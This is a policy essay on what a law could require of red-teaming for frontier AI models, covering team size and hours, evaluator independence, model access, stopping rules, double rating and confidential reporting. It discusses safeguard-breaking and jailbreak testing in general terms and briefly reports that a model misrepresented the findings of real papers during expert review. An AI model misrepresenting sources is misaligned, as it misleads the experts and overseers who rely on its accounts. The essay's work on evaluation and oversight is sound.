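The UK government is developing best practice but not trying to make it compulsory. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute set out a plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to develop technical practices with companies and other partners. The institute warned that AI progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, especially since some risks now emerge while a model is still in development. The resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

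AISI depends on the companies whose practices it wants to improve. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to demand access to models. They report that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI's record of breaking safeguards gives its advice weight, but companies could ignore that advice.

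An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's ten members include the EU, the UK and the United States. The Code of Practice already lists the network, under its former name, as a possible source of information about risks, so its guidance on methods could be adopted in EU practice. Companies would still face no penalty for departing from it.

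In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary guidance. Its 2024 profile on generative AI distinguishes expert red teams from those made up of the general public, and notes that the quality of results is related to the testers' background and expertise. A January 2025 draft on the misuse of foundation models covers measuring dangerous abilities and testing safeguards in more detail. Neither document sets a legal minimum for team size or hours.

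The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42, and the OECD reports that AISI contributes to it. The committee's series on testing AI includes a technical specification for red-teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, which was still in development in 2025. Publication alone would not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. California already requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, so a finished specification could affect what they disclose there before it changes their legal position in the EU.

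The table shows which parts of an exercise each instrument fixes.

| Instrument and force | Team | Time | Access | Method | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: binding | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Standardised and state of the art, with adversarial testing | Provider documents the testing |
| Code of Practice: voluntary, with commitments for signatories | Technical and hazard expertise, indicative qualifications, outside evaluators with two exceptions | Enough for competent work, 20 business days as an example | Adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards | Valid and reproducible, elicitation at least matching relevant attackers | Detailed report to the AI Office, with samples |
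| SB 53: binding | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Developer's published framework | Public summary of assessments, results and outside involvement |
| RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed | Developer's published framework | Public disclosure similar to California's |
| Executive Order 14409: voluntary for developers | Government agencies, no public qualifications | Up to 30 days' early access | Government access to covered models | Classified cyber benchmark | No public standard |
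| White House accord: voluntary | Internal team and external auditor, no published qualifications | Deadlines for setting up, none for finishing an audit | Not fixed | No red-teaming method | Board committee reviews compliance |
| NIST guidance: voluntary | Advice on expertise | No minimum | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| UK best practice and ISO/IEC specification: in preparation | No binding minimum | No binding minimum | No binding minimum | No binding minimum | No binding minimum |

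## What a legal minimum could fix, element by element

### Four kinds of rule

A legislature could fill the gaps in these laws and codes with four kinds of rule. An input rule sets what goes into an exercise, such as the number of experts, their hours and the version of the model they get. A process rule sets the steps, such as having the developer write down its threat model before testing begins. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish certain facts or send them to a regulator, without otherwise governing the test. A performance rule sets a standard the test must reach, such as eliciting at least as much from the model as a defined attacker could.

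Input requirements are the easiest to check, because an inspector can count people and hours, but those counts don't show whether the team is competent. Performance requirements are closest to what the public needs to know, but they are the hardest to check, because someone has to define the attacker and show that the testers are as capable. Process rules make results easier to trust but don't determine how hard the testers try. Disclosure is the least burdensome requirement and helps only if someone can act on the information. DORA combines input and process requirements, SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, and the NRC's design basis threat is the closest of the three to a performance rule.

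### Two developers, two panels

Suppose two developers test whether similar models can help with biological weapons when the safeguards are off, and neither finds anything alarming. Developer A uses three experts for 20 eight-hour days each, or 480 expert-hours. Developer B uses forty experts for four hours each, or 160 expert-hours. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
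|---|---|---|
| Input: at least 300 hours in total | Passes | Fails |
| Input: at least ten experts | Fails | Passes |
| Input: testing spread over at least 20 working days | Passes | Passes only if it staggers the sessions |
| Process: written threat model and instructions, two raters for each serious finding | Depends on its records | Depends on its records |
| Disclosure: publish headcount, hours and model version | Passes if it publishes them | Passes if it publishes them |
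| Performance: match one specialist who works for 100 hours | Passes if its experts are as able | Fails, because nobody worked for more than four |
| Performance: match ten specialists who work for three months | Fails | Fails |

A's experts have time to pursue an idea. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak and Astra's first browser attack would each have taken longer than any of B's sessions, so B's experts would have had to pass notes to one another to complete them.

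B is more likely to recruit an expert who can recognise a particular danger. Suppose only one expert in 20 has the necessary specialism, and both developers recruit at random. The chance of having at least one such expert is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, for A and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, for B, though each of B's experts would have only four hours to notice the danger. The 3/T bound would favour A, with at most one find every 160 hours against one every 53 for B, but it treats every expert's hours as interchangeable.

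A developer could also divide A's 480 hours into two stages. Twenty experts could survey the model for four hours each, and the five with the most promising leads could then pursue those leads for 80 hours each. The survey would have about a 64% chance of including the rare specialist. No experiment has compared a staged panel with the other two designs, so a law should allow staged panels without requiring them.

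A legal minimum based on any single number would encourage box-ticking. If the law set only the number of testers, A would have a reason to replace its month of work with afternoon sessions. B could meet a minimum based only on hours by keeping the same people for longer, however little they knew. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

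The best answer to this objection is to check whether the panel can find problems that are already known. Restoring a known weakness does this for safeguards. For capabilities, the developer could give the panel an older model with a dangerous ability that an earlier panel documented confidentially. A panel that missed the ability would fail, even if it had worked the required hours. The check would take some expert time, but it would make the minimum number of hours much harder to satisfy with a token effort.

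### Dividing up the seven elements

For each element of a red-teaming exercise, the table suggests what a law could fix, what the developer should have to justify, and what the law should leave alone.

| Element | Fixed by law | Justified by the developer | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | At least one low-skilled and one highly skilled attacker for each hazard | Attackers' resources and routes to harm | Unexpected dangers that experts decide to pursue |
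| Team skills | At least three hazard specialists, tested on known cases | Mix of specialisms, any exception | Academic titles |
| Independence | No ownership, other significant business or pay tied to findings | Choice of evaluator | Whether evaluators work inside the company |
| Access | Version with the fewest safeguards, record of refused requests | Tools and choice of snapshot | Technical set-up |
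| Time and stopping rule | Minimum hours per specialist, restart after a fix | Total time beyond the minimum | Daily schedule |
| Instructions and double rating | Written instructions, two raters for each serious finding | Scales and decision rule | Wording of the tasks |
| Report and confidential annex | Core facts, maximum delay | Each redaction | Layout |

### Threat model

A performance rule needs a definition of the attacker, which a legislature could write. The Code of Practice already defines one for model theft, as ten professionals with €1 million. A definition for biological misuse might specify three scientists with relevant doctorates, a small laboratory and a year to work. At 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, they would work 6,000 hours in total. A's panel, at 480 hours, would have covered 8% of that. No developer is likely to run a year-long panel before each release, so every developer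 would fail a literal performance rule. A workable version would require the developer to explain how 480 hours of testing support a conclusion about 6,000 hours of misuse.

The statute's rule on attackers can be just a duty to consider both low-skilled and highly skilled ones, while the regulator revises their budgets, tools and skills in guidance. This would avoid most of the problem that critics see in detailed rules, which is that they freeze methods. An attacker defined in 2026 may be outdated by 2028, when amateurs have better tools, and Ziosi and co-authors warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. Even this short duty would change practice, because company thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern low-skilled attackers. A law should also let experts depart from the protocol, since capability red-teaming is partly a search for dangers missing from existing threat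 models.

### Team skills and models that outperform their testers

No experiment supports a particular number of experts, but three is defensible because two can then rate the third's findings. The mix of specialisms has to depend on the threat model, so the developer should choose it and give reasons.

Expert time is scarce, and A's and B's designs use it differently. If 50 qualified virologists worldwide were each willing to test models for 20 days a year, they would supply 1,000 expert-days. A's exercise takes 60 expert-days, so the pool could serve 16 models a year. B's takes 20, enough for 50 models, but B has to find 40 of the 50 people. A high minimum headcount could therefore be harder to meet than a high minimum number of hours. DORA lets a firm hire less experienced testers if it records how it offsets the risk. A similar exception would help here, provided the regulator sees each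 use of it.

The supply of expert red-teamers may grow. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, including red-teaming (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). But money cannot quickly produce people with decades of experience in weapons defence.

A harder problem is that some models now have more expertise than their testers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Astra scored more than twice as high as SecureBio's virologists on questions about laboratory problems.

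Experts can still judge a model that outperforms them on average when its answers are easier to check than to produce. A security specialist who could never have found a browser flaw can still run the exploit to see whether it works. Biologists often lack such a clear check, but they can still catch mistakes. SecureBio's reviewers found possible problems in a DNA design that had earned full marks, and Anthropic's panels noticed when Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the findings of real papers.

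A correct idea that no panel member recognises as correct is more worrying, because the experts would give it a low score and the developer would be wrongly reassured. Adding experts helps if they overlook different things. If each independently has a 40% chance of missing the idea, two will both miss it 16% of the time, and three will all miss it about 6% of the time. But if the idea is new to the whole field, they will tend to miss it together, and a tenth expert adds little. Anthropic's uplift scale has a related limit. Its top mark describes a model comparable to a world-leading expert, so a panel has no way to record that a model has gone further.

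Doctorates and years of experience, the Code's main indicators, don't show whether someone can judge such a model. A qualification rule would also need a calibration test, in which raters judge plans or predictions whose real outcomes only the organiser knows. Unpublished results from harmless experiments would be suitable. The test has to be fairly long, because 20 cases would identify only the weakest raters. A rater who judges 16 of 20 cases correctly has an observed accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%.

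The rule could let raters consult an AI model from another developer after recording their own score. This might reveal something they had missed, although the second model might also make the same mistakes as the tested one. Most importantly, raters need to be able to answer "cannot judge", and the developer should have to treat that answer as an unresolved risk. Anthropic has already applied similar reasoning at its lower biological threshold, where it strengthened protections because it could not rule out significant help from the model. At the higher threshold, this approach could tighten safeguards unnecessarily, because of the panel's limits rather than the model's abilities. That is still better than leaving safeguards too weak when the risk is a weapon that could kill many people.

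### Independence and evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. The first teams mostly examine how models behave in training and internal use and how much AI speeds up research. Their contracts are the best available guide to what developers will accept from independent testers of any kind, though the teams do not replace a panel of virologists.

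Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and said that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and computing credit.

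Publication was the difficult issue. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that they were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic then reached an agreement with METR. The company cannot veto a report, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

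METR's first publications show what those terms allow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing that doubt, which is evidence of independence.

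Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR's judgement.

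In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, October 2026), Aswad asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. These first results suggest that it can create meaningful scrutiny. But oversight usually means that someone can insist on an answer or a remedy, and an evaluator that depends on the company's invitation cannot.

OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to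 attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Another team, from Transluce, has six weeks starting in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction could be very damaging if developers applied it to expert red-teaming, because capability panels often test helpful-only versions that the public never receives.

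Critics told NPR that OpenAI had promised more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. A biological panel needs access to a model without safeguards more than it needs internal messages. Talking to staff could still help the panel, for instance by revealing that engineers had seen an ability the test plan didn't cover.

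A law could turn part of this into fixed conditions. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It states that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. An inspector could check all of these conditions. The one on other business would require a close look at Accenture, which helps businesses deploy AI and might earn money from deploying Anthropic's models.

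The list would not cover some conflicts. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI never owned Goodfire, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable. Evaluators should therefore have to disclose acquisition talks and job offers as well as contracts.

The developer's power to choose its evaluator is harder to regulate. A regulator could ask the developer to propose three qualified teams, then select one itself. This would keep some freedom of contract and give teams less financial reason to please the client. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a more independent arrangement for the US government's cyber assessments, in which federally funded research centres that do not rely on developers' money would assess the models and cleared agencies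 would keep the final decision. It concedes that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Non-profits that work unpaid also avoid this conflict of interest, but a law cannot count on them to test every frontier model.

According to Reuters, the measures developers have discussed to prevent leaks of their secrets include barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could worsen the shortage of testers. The restriction may be reasonable for someone who reads training code, but applying it to a virologist who only questions the model would shrink a small pool for little benefit. Any law that permits exclusivity should therefore limit it to people who see commercially sensitive systems.

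### Mandatory outside testing and the charge of regulatory capture

Embedded evaluation is still voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation requiring frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

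David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A rule can serve large companies by imposing costs that they barely notice but new competitors cannot afford.

The cost of the experts' time looks modest. Professional testers in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed earned up to $2,000 for ten hours. At that rate, A's 480 hours would cost $96,000 and B's 160 hours $32,000. Weapons specialists may charge much more, but even at ten times that rate, A would pay less than $1 million. Secure premises, preparation and computing would cost extra, but a company with the money to train a frontier model can probably afford the testing.

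The charge is stronger against the requirement to host evaluators. A large company can give a permanent outside team offices, equipment and staff to answer its questions, while a company with 50 employees might struggle to. A minimum should therefore require qualified outside testing but let smaller developers arrange it without hosting a team, for example through a shared panel or a publicly funded centre. Whether the minimum applies should depend on what the model can do. A small company with a weak model should be exempt, but not one whose model could help design a pathogen, because the company's size does not reduce the harm.

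Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan, but it doesn't show that mandatory testing is a bad idea. The greater risk of capture comes from who writes the test standards and picks the testers. The companies now do much of both, so a law that gave those decisions to a regulator could reduce their influence. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. These lawmakers are likely to rely on the industry's advice, so it's important that they also hear from evaluators who don't work for it.

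### Access

For capability tests, a law can require testing of the model version with the fewest safeguards. Tools are harder to specify in advance, because a list written for today's models would soon omit something an attacker would use. The law should instead require the developer to show that its experts had at least the tools available to the attackers in its threat model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is not enough, because some dangers arise while the company is still using a model internally and others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. The argument is strongest for models that act against their developers' wishes. Expert red-teaming mainly concerns misuse by people outside the company, so the released version is the natural one to test,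 though a thief could obtain an earlier one. If a panel tests an early snapshot, the developer should repeat a sample of the tasks on the final model. Anthropic left this gap when it assumed that two versions of Mythos 5 had broadly similar abilities.

Transluce's agreement contains a clause worth copying, under which it will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a record would take almost no effort to produce and would discourage a developer from quietly refusing the most important request. But recording access wouldn't ensure that the test was good. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

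### Time and a stopping rule

A numerical minimum is easiest to justify for time, provided the law counts hours spent with the model, not calendar days. The Code's 20 business days include preparation and analysis. A rule could instead require at least three qualified specialists to spend 40 hours each with the model. A would pass comfortably. B would fail despite having forty experts, because each spends only four hours.

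Requiring at least 120 hours of safeguard testing without finding a flaw would rule out token tests. The developer should still have to justify stopping at the minimum, and the count should restart after each fix.

Capability tests need a different stopping point, because there is no vulnerability to patch. A sensible rule would let the panel stop once further sessions neither raised its highest rating nor revealed a new kind of help. If an expert's best plan came on the last afternoon, that would be a reason to continue testing. Nobody has tried this rule in a controlled study. A regulator should offer it as a default that developers may replace if they can defend an alternative.

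A law must also specify how often to repeat the work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly. That schedule suits evaluators who watch a company's internal practices, but it suits a weapons panel poorly, because the members have other jobs and would find less each month in an unchanged model. It makes more sense to tie the panel's work to a new model, a substantial rise in ability or a change in safeguards. Anthropic's three Mythos releases between June and November would each have triggered at least a check of whether a new panel was necessary.

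### Instructions and double rating

The developer should have to write its instructions, rating scales and decision rule before the test, and record any later changes. These process rules could apply to every exercise without making the exercises identical. For example, a biological panel could rate uplift on a scale while a cyber team counted working exploits.

Double rating can be a fixed requirement because it takes little time. If A's panel produced 60 serious findings and a second expert spent half an hour on each, the extra work would take 30 hours, about 6% of the panel's time. The law should require the developer to choose between a median and a mean before seeing the scores. For severe hazards, one good rule would be to investigate further whenever any expert gives the top rating, even if every other expert disagrees.

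Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI, where there is no settled way to measure the risk and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Expert ratings of weapon plans share some of this weakness. Another specialist can check a score of 2 more easily if it comes with a written reason, such as a missing laboratory step. Raters should therefore have to give reasons, and the regulator could use them to improve its guidance instead of writing today's scales into law.

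### The report and its confidential annex

The law could require the public report to state at least how many experts took part, their fields and conflicts of interest, how many hours they spent with the model, which versions and tools they used, what access they did not get, and how far their ratings differed. None of these details would help anyone make a weapon, and STREAM already supplies wording for some of them.

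The dangerous details, including the tasks, the most alarming conversations and any working exploits, belong in a confidential annex for the regulator. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has a similar split, with the complete, unredacted findings going to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is a useful reader, but if the law relies on the annex to judge compliance, a public authority should receive it too.

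Developers should have to explain their redactions, because some protect the public and others mainly protect the developer. Withholding exploit code can prevent harm to the public. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's report were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is mainly a commercial concern, although faster competitors might also bring risks sooner. Either reason can justify leaving something out of a public report, but neither is a good reason to keep it from the regulator. The public version should also show whether a conclusion depends on evidence left out of it, as METR's agreement allowed.

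A law could adopt the Code's normal limit of 30 business days on publication delays, with an extension only when the regulator agrees that early publication would endanger people. A short delay makes sense when an exploit still works. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication periods.

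A regulator that collected annexes from every developer would hold weapon plans and unpatched exploits that would attract spies. It should therefore receive the ratings, reasons and records of procedure, but inspect the most hazardous material on the developer's premises. Developers would have to preserve that material unchanged so that an inspector could compare it with the report months later.
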